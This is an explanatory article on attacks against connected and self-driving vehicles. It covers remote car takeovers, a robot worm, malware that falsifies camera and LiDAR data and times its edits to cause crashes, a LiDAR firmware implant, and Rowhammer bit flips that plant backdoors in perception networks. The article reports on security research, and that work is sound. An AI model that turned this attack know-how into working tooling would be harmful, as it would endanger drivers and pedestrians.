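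Suppliers may introduce weaknesses unintentionally. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists badly integrated third-party components among the new risks of self-driving cars. Vinucci told McManus that checking every line of every supplier's code is practically impossible. A malicious supplier could also hide an implant in a sensor, behind all the outward-facing defences.

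### Where the reported flaws lie

Basu, Staron and colleagues, of the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, counted flaws across these routes in *Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles* (2026). They collected 413 automotive flaws reported from January 2022 to September 2024, mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, and classified each by the software it affects, its severity and the stage of development at which it arose. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, gives the largest groups:

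| Location | Share of the 413 flaws |
|---|---|
| External applications | 36.2% |
| Chips and embedded software | 23.5% |
| Telematics (units that record and transmit the car's data) | 14.8% |

The flaws arose most often in writing the code, and next most often in the design. Some were very basic, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation, the same mistake that let Shah and Curry in.

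The share of recorded flaws that are in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, according to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026). Part of the increase could come from a change in what researchers look at, because a flaw enters the database only after someone has found and reported it. A change in classification is a less likely explanation, because the external share still rose when Basu and colleagues applied the earlier study's method to the new records.

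Nordqvist reported in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (2026) that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating. Such ratings generally measure damage to a computer system and its data. A flaw that exposes a million customers' addresses can therefore score higher than one that delays braking by half a second, so an analyst concerned with crashes has to re-rank the flaws.

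A cloud flaw exposed data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars, in a leak that became public in December 2024. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that the data included owners' addresses and the exact positions of their cars. The leak gave nobody control of a car, but an attacker could have used the positions to choose where to wait at the roadside.

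*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found an even larger share of flaws outside the car. It counted 321 there, or 49.5% of its collection, including 245 in cloud platforms. This share isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes charging stations as well as apps and cloud platforms. Each connected car in the study depended on an average of 5.1 cloud platforms. Some apps matched commands to cars using only the vehicle identification number, which a passer-by can read through the windscreen on many cars.

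Basu and colleagues also ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in automotive software and found vulnerabilities in 827 libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that many programs share. A car doesn't necessarily run the vulnerable part of a library, and the 413 flaws don't show how many cars an attacker could enter.

### From the foothold to the brakes

Researchers have demonstrated complete attacks several times, from gaining access to controlling physical functions. In the earliest case, described in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Checkoway and colleagues connected a laptop to the diagnostic port inside an ordinary saloon car. They could stop the engine, lock individual brakes or prevent the driver from braking, and they repeated some of these tests on a closed runway with the car moving.

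The car had two internal networks, a slower one for comforts such as the radio and a faster one for the engine and brakes. Its telematics unit was connected to both. The team changed this unit's software from the slower network, although the designers had assumed that only the faster, more trusted network could do this to a unit connected to both. A compromised radio could then have sent commands to the brakes through the telematics unit. The team also showed that malicious code could erase itself after a crash.

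*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) showed that attackers could take over the same kind of car without touching it. This answered critics who had said that anyone with a laptop inside the car could just as well cut the brake lines. The researchers got in through a music file on a CD, a workshop's diagnostic device, Bluetooth and a phone call to the car's built-in modem. The workshop attack could spread by itself from one diagnostic device to another, and from each device to the cars it served.

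The researchers told the manufacturer privately and left its name out of both papers. *Wired* reported in 2015 that the manufacturer was General Motors, which had needed almost five years to close the cellular route completely. In 2010 the company had no ready way to update the software in millions of cars over the air.

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek brought the problem to public attention by hacking a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a highway. They disabled the accelerator, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. At low speed they could also disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, a limit that later summaries often leave out.

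The Jeep's infotainment computer couldn't send messages to the brakes directly and had to go through a second chip. But that chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so Miller and Valasek replaced its program with their own. The mobile operator, Sprint, later blocked the connections that the attack relied on, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. These measures blocked that route into the vehicle, but the CAN bus still had no way to verify who had sent a message.

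In 2018, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, demonstrated a remote path from a Tesla's cellular or Wi-Fi connection to its Autopilot computer. Tesla closed that path after the lab reported it. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined what an attacker with root access (full control of the operating system) could do on a Model S with a later software version.

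Root access alone did not let the lab control the steering. A smaller chip sat between the Autopilot computer and the steering unit, each steering message carried a counter and a timestamp, and a separate bus provided a further check, so forged messages failed. The lab then altered the running program that produces the genuine steering messages, making it send an angle of the attacker's choice with the correct counter and timestamp. Because these messages came from the legitimate sender, they passed the checks, and the researchers were able to steer the car with a gamepad.

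The degree of control depended on what the car was doing:

| Situation | Control of the steering |
|---|---|
| Parked | Unlimited |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | At about 8 km/h, because the computer behaved as if the car were parking |
| Adaptive cruise control at high speed | Unlimited |
| Cruise control off | One brief opportunity |

The steering unit accepted the Autopilot computer's commands most freely when the computer was supposed to be driving. This is a concern for robotaxis, where the computer is always supposed to be driving. The Autopilot computer also received the camera images and passed them between programs in shared memory, so malware with the same access could change what the car detects.

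The CAN bus's successor, CAN XL, is also vulnerable. It carries more data and may become the main network for driver assistance. *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (Georgia Tech, 2026) reports that Tang, Serag and colleagues found seven new flaws in it. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, or send different information to different units. Sending different information could defeat a safety check in which two units compare their results on the assumption that both received the same message.

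The team confirmed the flaws on commercial hardware in a test setup that mimicked a car's network. The attacks don't provide a way into the car, and few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. But the flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it has them. The standard's core rules for messages and errors also keep all the known weaknesses of older versions. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on the classic CAN bus. The researchers have proposed changes to the rules, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its product.

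### Robots that infect one another

Apart from the worm among workshop devices, all these attacks on cars needed somebody to choose the target. A worm is malware that finds and infects new machines without help. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they named UniPwn, which would let a worm spread among four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree.

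The robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Every robot used the same key to protect that exchange, and the software didn't check the settings properly before acting on them. Anyone nearby could gain full control of a robot, and an infected robot could find and infect others within range. Unitree said within days that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them. Makris and Finisterre had shown that a worm was possible but didn't report an outbreak.

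Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many new machines each infected one infects in turn:

R = n × v × p

Here n is the number of robots that come within range before someone cleans the infected one, v is the share of them with the flaw, and p is the chance that an attempt works. Suppose a warehouse has n = 10, v = 0.8 and p = 0.5. Then R = nvp = 4, so one infected robot infects about four others, and those infect about sixteen, until they run out of new neighbours. The infection dies out if R stays below 1, which here requires v below 0.2, so the owner would have to repair more than three-quarters of the vulnerable robots. Repairing half would only slow the worm.

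A robotaxi depot resembles that warehouse because many identical cars are parked side by side for hours. Private cars on a road pass one another in seconds and run different software, which lowers all three numbers. A server is the bigger danger for private cars, since a malicious update can reach every car of a model without spreading from car to car.

### The record of real attacks

As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a malicious attacker remotely taking over the steering, brakes or accelerator of a moving car. Pentz told McManus that month that most of the weaknesses appear only in research and that there is no record of such attacks, either because criminals lack the technology or because the reward is too small. His company sells security tests to carmakers, so he has little reason to play down the threat.

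*How hackers turned Russian cars into pumpkins* (2026), a November episode of the podcast Smashing Security, describes an extortion scheme in which the dashboard of a Chinese SUV goes dark while its owner is driving. Ten minutes later, a caller offers to return the car's digital key for $550. If the account is accurate, criminals have already interfered with cars on the road for money. The episode's summary doesn't mention steering or braking, and a driver can still pull over with a dead dashboard.

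Attacks that disable or steal parked cars are better established. Two of them required no knowledge of how the cars drive. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to a remote immobiliser system, and more than 100 customers found their cars disabled or their horns honking nonstop. In January 2026 hackers attacked the servers of Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, and some owners could no longer unlock or start their cars with the app.

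The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited contains 17 that are relevant to cars and date from the period Basu and colleagues studied. Attackers may have exploited these flaws in other products that run the same software, so the figure isn't a count of attacks on cars. Most of the 413 flaws didn't appear in any of the sources on exploitation that the team checked.

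The absence of a documented takeover is only limited evidence that vehicles are safe. Carmakers rarely publish their investigations, and a crash caused by malware could pass for driver error or an ordinary software fault, especially if the code erased itself afterwards, as Koscher and colleagues showed it could. The risk may also grow over the next few years. In a 2026 survey cited by McManus, 83% of automotive software developers thought it likely that vehicles would be significant targets within three years. McManus also writes that cars are becoming more vulnerable to hackers as they contain more technology, especially to hackers using AI.

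## Malware that falsifies sensor data

Malware can cause a crash by falsifying the sensor readings that a car's driving software relies on. In 2020, Jha and colleagues built RoboTack, which calculates when to alter the car's camera images. In 2026, two researchers at Duke University tested an implant in a laser scanner. The implant has no model of driving and stays inactive until someone nearby sends it a light signal.

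### Tampering on the camera link

RoboTack only works if an attacker can change images on their way from the camera to the driving computer. As evidence that this is possible, Jha and colleagues cite *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras*, a test published in 2018 by the security firm Argus, now called PlaxidityX. The firm's researchers connected a type of rear-view camera that carmakers were already using to a computer that simulated a driver-assistance unit and a compromised control unit. The driver-assistance unit accepted any packet that carried the camera's network address, and the camera obeyed commands from any sender. The researchers told the camera to stop streaming, played a recording in place of the live video, and then switched the camera back on.

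PlaxidityX suggests authenticating or encrypting the video, but warns that this could slow down a stream that the car has to process in real time. The camera's command channel is less time-sensitive and could be protected more easily. The test covered one camera on a bench, and other models work differently.

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, describe a thief who wants to make a car stop gently and then rob it. They inserted stop signs and red lights into the camera video of a Kia Niro with an experimental driving computer. They could replace a whole frame, a horizontal strip covering less than a tenth of the picture, or a small patch. They checked whether an object detector recognised the false signs, but not whether a car would brake for them.

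In *Field Testing and Detection of Camera Interference for Autonomous Driving*, Park and Kim (2024) physically tapped the network of a production Genesis G80 and sent the left camera's data to the display for the front camera. The display stopped showing a usable picture. They argue that the same method would work against the driving module because it receives images in the same way, but they demonstrated it only on the display.

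Peri and Wool also looked for a defence that needs no cryptography. They first tried programs that detect odd sequence numbers or sudden changes in the picture. These caught simple attacks, but a slightly more careful attacker could evade them. They then proposed changing the width of each frame by a small random number of pixels. If an attacker inserts a stop sign prepared for a different width, the sign is distorted and the detector doesn't recognise it. The best attack against this defence kept a stop sign in the video for 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success, whereas stopping a vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds.

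That result assumes that the attacker can reuse parts of the previous frame but has no time to alter the current one. Jha and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, whose dedicated hardware changes each frame as it passes along the cable. The altered frame would keep the width the computer requested, so the random widths would probably give little protection.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes road users from a roadside camera's video by pasting in background from earlier frames. The attack cut the detector's output by up to 97.59%, and several tools for spotting doctored images had trouble distinguishing the altered frames from authentic ones. It took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, limiting it to roughly 6 to 14 frames a second. The method relies on a fixed camera, since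 the background behind a pedestrian changes constantly when the camera is on a moving car. It could still endanger cars that receive warnings from a junction's cameras, because the warning system might report that the road is clear while someone is crossing.

### RoboTack's three modules

RoboTack has three modules, which select a target, choose the moment and alter the image.

The scenario matcher applies a few fixed rules to the object closest to the car. If the object is in the car's lane or about to enter it, the matcher selects an attack that makes the object appear to leave the lane or disappear. If the object is beside the lane or on its way out, the matcher selects an attack that makes it appear to move in. The matcher doesn't fake a movement that the object is already making.

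The safety hijacker decides when to start and how long to continue. It uses the safety potential, which is the safe distance minus the stopping distance. A small neural network takes the current safety potential δ and the object's relative speed v and acceleration a, and predicts the safety potential after k false frames. If f stands for that prediction, the length of the attack is

K = the smallest k ≤ K_max for which f(v, a, δ, k) ≤ γ

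Here γ is the level of safety potential that the attacker considers dangerous, and K_max is the longest attack that could still pass for an ordinary detector error. If no k meets both conditions, the malware waits.

The car approaching the stalled van at 15 metres per second has a safety potential of 22.5 metres. If false images keep the car from braking, and the camera takes 15 frames a second, the safety potential shrinks by one metre per frame. After 19 frames it is 3.5 metres, just under a danger level of 4 metres. If K_max were 15 frames, the malware would have to wait four more frames before starting. This calculation assumes that the car holds its speed. The neural network also learns from simulations how the driving software reacts, for instance when it starts emergency braking.

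The trajectory hijacker then changes pixels in the camera image so that the detector's box around the target shifts slightly to one side. The shift must stay within one standard deviation of the detector's normal error, and the box must stay close enough to its predicted position for the tracker to link it to the same object. Once the object appears to have moved far enough sideways, the module stops increasing the shift and maintains the false path. The shifting phase usually took 4 to 20 of the attack's 10 to 65 frames. To make an object disappear, the module drops the condition that the tracker must still recognise it.

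### Why small errors pass the Kalman filter

RoboTack's errors all point the same way, so the Kalman filter gradually follows them and registers sideways movement. An alarm could flag detections that are too far from the filter's prediction, but a low threshold would cause frequent false alarms. Jha and colleagues measured the errors of YOLOv3, the object detector in their tests, during ten minutes of simulated driving and found that the errors in box position followed a bell curve. This means about 32% of normal readings lie more than one standard deviation from the average. At 15 frames a second, an alarm set at that level would go off about five times a second for every object. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold higher, and RoboTack's shifts stay below it.

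An alarm could instead look for drift across many frames, but if the pushing phase lasts only four frames, the alarm has just 0.27 seconds of data. Attacks that make an object disappear exploit the fact that, even without an attack, YOLOv3 sometimes misses an object for many frames in a row. The gaps that RoboTack caused were no longer than the 99th percentile of these natural gaps.

This malware is also hard to detect from the load it puts on the computer. RoboTack increased use of the graphics processor by 4% and used almost none of the main processor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* found something similar on two kinds of small robot car.

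 In these 2026 tests, an attacker who altered the model's output in transit caused large steering errors with hardly any extra computing.

### Crashes in simulation, and the time a defender has

Jha and colleagues tested RoboTack on version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a LiDAR and two cameras that took 15 frames a second, but no radar. There were five scenarios: a slower car ahead, a pedestrian crossing the road illegally, a parked car, a pedestrian standing in the parking lane, and mixed traffic. The first two tested whether the malware could cause a crash:

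| Real situation | What the false images showed | Altered frames (median) | Crashes | Crashes with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian disappears | 14 | 119 of 144 (82.6%) | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 | 116 of 138 (84.1%) | 3.5% |
| Slower car ahead | Car disappears | 48 | 32 of 101 (31.7%) | 4.4% |
| Slower car ahead | Car leaves the lane | 65 | 32 of 185 (17.3%) | 2.8% |

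In total, RoboTack caused crashes in 299 of 568 runs. When the researchers switched off the safety hijacker and started the same kinds of attack at random times, 29 of 568 runs ended in a crash. Choosing the moment made the attack about ten times as effective. In mixed traffic, with the target and type of attack also chosen at random, none of the 131 runs ended in a crash.

In the tests of false obstacles, RoboTack made the parked car and the standing pedestrian appear to move into the lane. The self-driving car braked hard in 140 of 148 runs with the parked car and 106 of 135 runs with the pedestrian.

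Jha and colleagues report success rates of 84.1% against pedestrians and 31.7% against vehicles, but these figures are for the more successful attack in each case. The rates for both attacks together are 83% and 22%. The researchers counted a run as a crash if the safety potential fell below 4 metres, because the simulator halted when objects came closer than that.

At 45 km/h, the usual speed in these tests, a car travels 12.5 metres per second, or 0.83 metres per frame. The shortest attack on a pedestrian lasts 14 frames, or 0.93 seconds, in which the car travels 11.7 metres. An attack of 48 frames lasts 3.2 seconds, in which the car travels 40 metres. The 40-metre figure is an upper estimate because the car slowed down behind the vehicle it was following. At 25 km/h, it would travel 22 metres in 3.2 seconds.

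A defence has to act well before the attack ends. A car travelling at 45 km/h and braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs 26 metres to stop, more than twice the distance it covers during the shortest attack. In every run that ended in a crash, Apollo attempted emergency braking too late.

In these tests, the attacker has the driving software's source code and live access to the camera, but the CAN bus is protected. The attacker also needs simulations of the target software to train the safety hijacker. The hijacker's predictions were off by about 1.5 metres for pedestrians and 5 metres for vehicles, and attacks succeeded less often when the error was larger. A software update that changes how a car brakes might therefore force the attacker to retrain the safety hijacker. The tests ran in software, so they don't show how hard it would be to install the hardware on a real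 camera cable.

### Driver-assistance software and the emergency brake

Most cars with automated driving features rely on a driver to step in. Researchers have studied such cars using openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners can install in hundreds of car models. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) installed malware on openpilot through a malicious update. The malware changes pixels in the image of the car ahead, so that openpilot overestimates the distance and speeds up.

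It uses a much simpler timing rule than RoboTack's neural network, attacking when the car is following too closely and still closing in. In 1,000 simulated drives without a driver or emergency brake, it caused a collision every time. With random timing, the same method succeeded in 3.5% of drives.

Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver, who reacted after 2.5 seconds, and an emergency brake. They compared the false images with malware that forged acceleration commands and left the images alone:

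| Emergency brake | Collisions with false images | Collisions with forged commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| On, using the same camera as openpilot | 82.6% | 20.3% |
| On, using an independent camera | 48.7% | No result reported |

Forged commands and false images worked about equally well against openpilot when the car had no emergency brake. When it had one that used the same camera as openpilot, the forged commands usually failed, but the false images defeated the brake too. This supports the argument by Jha and colleagues that false sensor data can also disable a car's backups.

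The team also tested the attack on a real Lexus, using a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear on the back. The Lexus normally followed the dummy at a safe distance, but under attack it drove into the dummy even though its emergency braking system was switched on. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, which would be too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. The researchers reported their findings to Comma.ai.

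*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of openpilot in simulation by adding 10 to 38 metres to its neural network's output for the distance to the car ahead. The change imitated the effect of a printed pattern, but malware that controls the network's output could make the same change. An emergency brake with independent data prevented every accident that the false distances would have caused. An emergency brake that used the falsified data prevented 19.17% of them, and a driver with no emergency brake prevented 40%.

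In the earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, a driver and an emergency brake with its own camera together stopped only about half of the attacks. One likely reason is that their malware changed the car's motion gradually, which delayed the brake. The teams also used different simulators, software versions and braking thresholds. Both found that an independent sensor helps a great deal, but a threat model shouldn't assume it will prevent every collision.

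An independent emergency brake helps less against false steering data. When Chen and colleagues falsified the curve that openpilot meant to follow, the brake prevented 40.83% of accidents. A driver without it prevented 48.33% when reacting after 2.5 seconds and 77.5% after one second. When they falsified distance and steering together, the driver alone prevented 69.17%. Adding the emergency brake and openpilot's own safety checks lowered this to about half, because the brake took priority over the driver's steering. Some of these accidents might have happened anyway, since openpilot hit a suddenly braking car in 10 of 20 runs without an attack.

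### An implant inside the laser scanner

The malware in these experiments has to analyse traffic to find a good moment to attack. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) let a person choose the moment instead. They put dormant code into the firmware of an Ouster OS1-128, a commercial LiDAR. The code can alter the data after the sensor processes the laser echoes and before it sends the point cloud to the vehicle, so the driving software receives altered data from the right sensor in the right format.

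The attacker activates the implant with a handheld light emitter. A LiDAR often receives two echoes from one pulse, for example when the beam clips the edge of a sign and then hits a wall, and it normally reports both. The emitter imitates these double echoes to send a short code. When the implant detects the code, it either stops the sensor's output, adds false objects or removes real ones. The light only triggers the implant, whereas in laser spoofing from outside the vehicle it creates the false objects. The attacker therefore doesn't have to aim precisely at a moving sensor or keep the light on it during the attack.

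The code takes about 0.4 seconds to send. Outdoors, it worked at distances of up to 300 feet (91 metres). It also worked on a LiDAR on a car driving past at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). At that top speed, the car travels about 6 metres while the code arrives. Indoors, the signal reached the sensor at about 150 feet (46 metres), even when reflected off walls and ceilings. It also reached the sensor from other floors through a stairwell. Hallyburton and Pajic report that the implant eventually activated in every trial, but they give no success rate per attempt.

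They also tested whether perception software would accept the false objects. An object detector they had trained to find people reported a false person in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%) of one recording. The false person's points were 1.3 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres, and those of real pedestrians were 2.3 centimetres apart at 3.7 metres. Spacing grows with distance, and in both cases it was a little over 0.6 centimetres per metre, so a filter that looks for unnatural spacing would not detect the false person.

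The most important tests used a tactical autonomous vehicle that ran unmodified production software and followed a route of satellite-navigation waypoints. The attacker stood about 100 feet (30 metres) away.

| What the implant did | What the vehicle did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the LiDAR's output | Made an emergency stop on a clear path | Fail-safe |
| Added people to the path | Tried to drive around them, then aborted its mission | Fail-safe |
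| Removed a traffic barrel from the data | Drove into the barrel | Fail-dangerous: the vehicle carried on into harm |

The vehicle handled a complete loss of LiDAR data safely, because missing data is easy to detect. It had no sign of a problem when falsified data arrived on time and showed an empty path. Even the emergency stop looked like the result of an ordinary sensor fault, so an operator might replace the LiDAR without suspecting an attack.

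Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each of these effects once, which shows that they are possible but not how reliable they are. Ouster's engineers helped them modify the firmware in a closed test environment, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could install such an implant. The researchers stress that they found no weakness in the products Ouster sells. They argue that a real attacker could get in through a supplier, an update or a maintenance tool. If the implant is already in the firmware when the manufacturer signs it, the signature will be valid.

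Outdoors, ambient light sometimes activated the implant by accident. A longer code would make this rarer but take longer to send. Accidental activation could expose the implant too early for the attacker, and could harm people near the vehicle even with no attacker present. The signal also failed to pass through the window of a commercial building.

### What each attacker needs

| | RoboTack | Laser-scanner implant |
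|---|---|---|
| Access beforehand | The target car's camera link or driving computer | The LiDAR's firmware, once |
| Knowledge of the driving software | Source code, and simulations for training | None |
| Other knowledge | How much error the detector normally makes | The code, and basic facts such as the LiDAR's wavelength |
| Presence during the attack | Nobody | Someone with an emitter, at up to 91 metres in tests |
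| Choice of moment | Calculated from the camera images | Up to the attacker, who gets no feedback from the implant |
| Sensors left intact | LiDAR | Cameras |
| Evidence | 568 simulated runs in the crash scenarios | One demonstration of each effect on a real vehicle |

Keeping the driving software secret would hinder RoboTack but not the implant, because an attacker using the implant can watch the road and remove an obstacle from the LiDAR's data as the vehicle approaches it. RoboTack needs nobody at the roadside, so it could attack cars in many cities at once. The implant could also affect many vehicles if a manufacturer unknowingly shipped it in a whole production run. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that one powerful emitter could then activate every infected sensor within range, though they tested only one sensor at a time.

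### Why sensor fusion failed

Both vehicles had an intact sensor that could have contradicted the false one. Whether this helps depends on how the software combines the two readings. A weighted average protects against errors in the less precise sensor, but not in the more precise one. The weights are based on precision under normal conditions and do not account for which sensor an attacker controls. Suppose a LiDAR has a typical error of 0.1 metres and a camera one of 2 metres. The weights are proportional to 1 ÷ 0.1² = 100 and 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25, so the LiDAR gets 99.75% of the total. A 10-metre error in the camera's distance shifts the combined estimate by only 2.5 centimetres, while the same error in the LiDAR's distance shifts it by almost 10 metres.

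This fits what happened to the tactical vehicle, whose cameras had a view of the barrel throughout. Hallyburton and Pajic didn't examine the vehicle's fusion software, but they infer from its behaviour that it relied heavily on the LiDAR to detect nearby obstacles.

RoboTack falsified camera data, and LiDAR gave better protection when the target was another vehicle than when it was a pedestrian. Attacks that targeted vehicles needed more altered frames and caused fewer crashes. But Apollo's LiDAR software missed pedestrians at distances where it detected vehicles. Since only the camera detected a distant pedestrian, the fusion software was slow to register the person even without an attack, and RoboTack only had to prolong that delay.

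When Zhou and colleagues added radar to their openpilot simulation, it reduced the distance error but didn't prevent the collision. They point out that a weighted average always keeps part of a false reading, and that some production cruise controls give the camera more weight than the radar.

A designer could replace the average with a rule. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the LiDAR detects an obstacle, an attacker who controls one of them can't hide a barrel, but can stop the car with a false one. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the reverse is true. Peri and Wool expect many cars to follow the first rule for safety reasons, which is why their thief needs to control only one camera. With three sensors, following the majority would protect the car from an attacker who controls one, but only for objects that all three can detect. An attacker who controls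 the camera could still hide a distant pedestrian whom the LiDAR misses, because only one sensor would then detect the pedestrian.

Fusion can also fail when every reading is genuine. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which the attacker impersonates the LiDAR in the system's internal messages and delays its real data. In simulation, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another run it braked for an object that was no longer there. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a rogue program may be able to join Autoware's message network if nobody has set up a security policy. Driving systems therefore need to check both who sent the data and when the sensor recorded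 it.

Some researchers want cars to share their sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. This gives each car more sources to compare, but an attacker could control some of them. In the 2026 study *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, false data from another participant made a simulated car brake hard on a clear road or hit an obstacle that seemed to be outside its lane. Producing the false data took about 36 milliseconds, fast enough for live use, but the study tested academic software and the attack required a suitable target near the victim. A car could ignore shared data when its own sensors are sufficient, but it can't reliably tell when they are, because it can't detect the hidden objects for which it most needs shared data.

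## Corrupting the model in memory

An attacker who changes the model that interprets a car's sensor readings can make the car misjudge the road even when every reading is genuine. While the car drives, its computer keeps the object detector's weights, the numbers the model has learned, in working memory. Malware with full control of that computer can overwrite them, but an ordinary program can't, because the operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory. The Rowhammer attack gets around this barrier by exploiting the memory chips instead of the software.

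### How Rowhammer changes a bit

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows and slowly lose their charge, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row makes the rows near it leak slightly faster. If a program reads the same rows thousands of times between two refreshes, it can flip a bit in a weak cell nearby. The attacking program reads only its own memory, which it is allowed to do, but the flipped bit may belong to another program.

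An attacker can change bits only in vulnerable memory cells. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of Rowhammer backdoors, puts the share of such cells at only 0.05%, and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker therefore first tests their own program's memory for weak cells. They then release that memory when the operating system is about to assign it to the model, and read the neighbouring rows until the bit changes. The copy of the model on disk stays intact, so secure boot, which checks software as the machine starts, doesn't detect the change.

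### What one bit does to a weight

The damage depends on how the model stores its numbers. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5. Changing one bit can produce very different results:

| Bit that changes | New value |
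|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Second fraction bit | 0.875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Top exponent bit | About 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

In the last case the exponent jumps from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷ × 1.5. Almost any input multiplied by that number gives a product so large that the other terms in the calculation barely affect the result.

Many models in small devices store their weights as 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, a form of compression called quantization. Each weight is a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. If a step is 1/127, the weight 0.75 becomes 95 steps. The top bit is worth 128 steps, so flipping it gives 95 − 128 = −33 steps, or about −0.26. The new value is wrong but still an ordinary size for a weight, and a single flip can never change a weight by more than 128 steps. Engineers have therefore regarded quantized models as fairly resistant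 to random memory errors.

### One bit as a backdoor

Early attacks needed several bit flips and close knowledge of the model. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes a search that uses the model's gradients to find a chain of bits to flip that will damage the model. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a model on real hardware by changing 10 of its 2.2 million bits. Each additional bit makes such an attack harder, because the attacker needs a weak memory cell in exactly the right place to flip it.

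Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one with their OneFlip attack. The last layer of an image classifier gives each class a score by multiplying the previous layer's outputs by weights and adding the results. OneFlip changes one small weight in this layer, which links a single output to the class the attacker wants. The attacker flips a lower exponent bit, which raises the weight to between 1 and 2, while most others lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would make the weight so large that it would ruin the model and reveal the attack. The attacker also computes a trigger, a faint pattern that makes the linked output unusually large when added to an image.

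In an example that Li and colleagues published with their code, the weight rose from 0.107 to 1.707. Suppose the output it multiplies is normally 0.1 and the trigger raises it to 10. The contribution to the attacker's class is then:

| | Original weight | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Image with trigger | 1.07 | 17.07 |

Only the combination of flip and trigger produces a large score. In tests on photographs of German traffic signs, the trigger alone produced the attacker's answer in 4.6% of cases and the flip alone in 3.3%, but together they produced it in 99.35%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.16 percentage points, from 90.85%. A conventional adversarial pattern meant to work on any image succeeded 28.5% of the time on the unaltered model.

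The attacker must have the model's weights and some sample images, and must run code on the same machine. Li and colleagues used two desktop computers and added the trigger digitally to 32-by-32-pixel images. Their project page describes a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but they did not test a printed trigger or a moving camera. An attacker who can insert the trigger on the camera link could already alter the image in other ways, so car designers would mainly need to worry about triggers that work on a real sign. Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low.

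*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes SOLEFLIP, which extends the idea to compressed models. *ROBBIN* points out that hammering also changes bits the attacker didn't choose and that earlier results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device, so the near-perfect success rates call for caution.

### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which often use GDDR, a type of memory designed for them. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in GDDR with Rowhammer. They found eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights.

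Two of the four flips changed the top exponent bit, which in this format turns 0.75 into 49,152. A single such flip cut one classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two changed the fraction and had almost no effect. The researchers moved the model in memory for each attempt so that the flip hit a different weight. It took eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all of the accuracy. They didn't need to know the weights, because so many are vulnerable.

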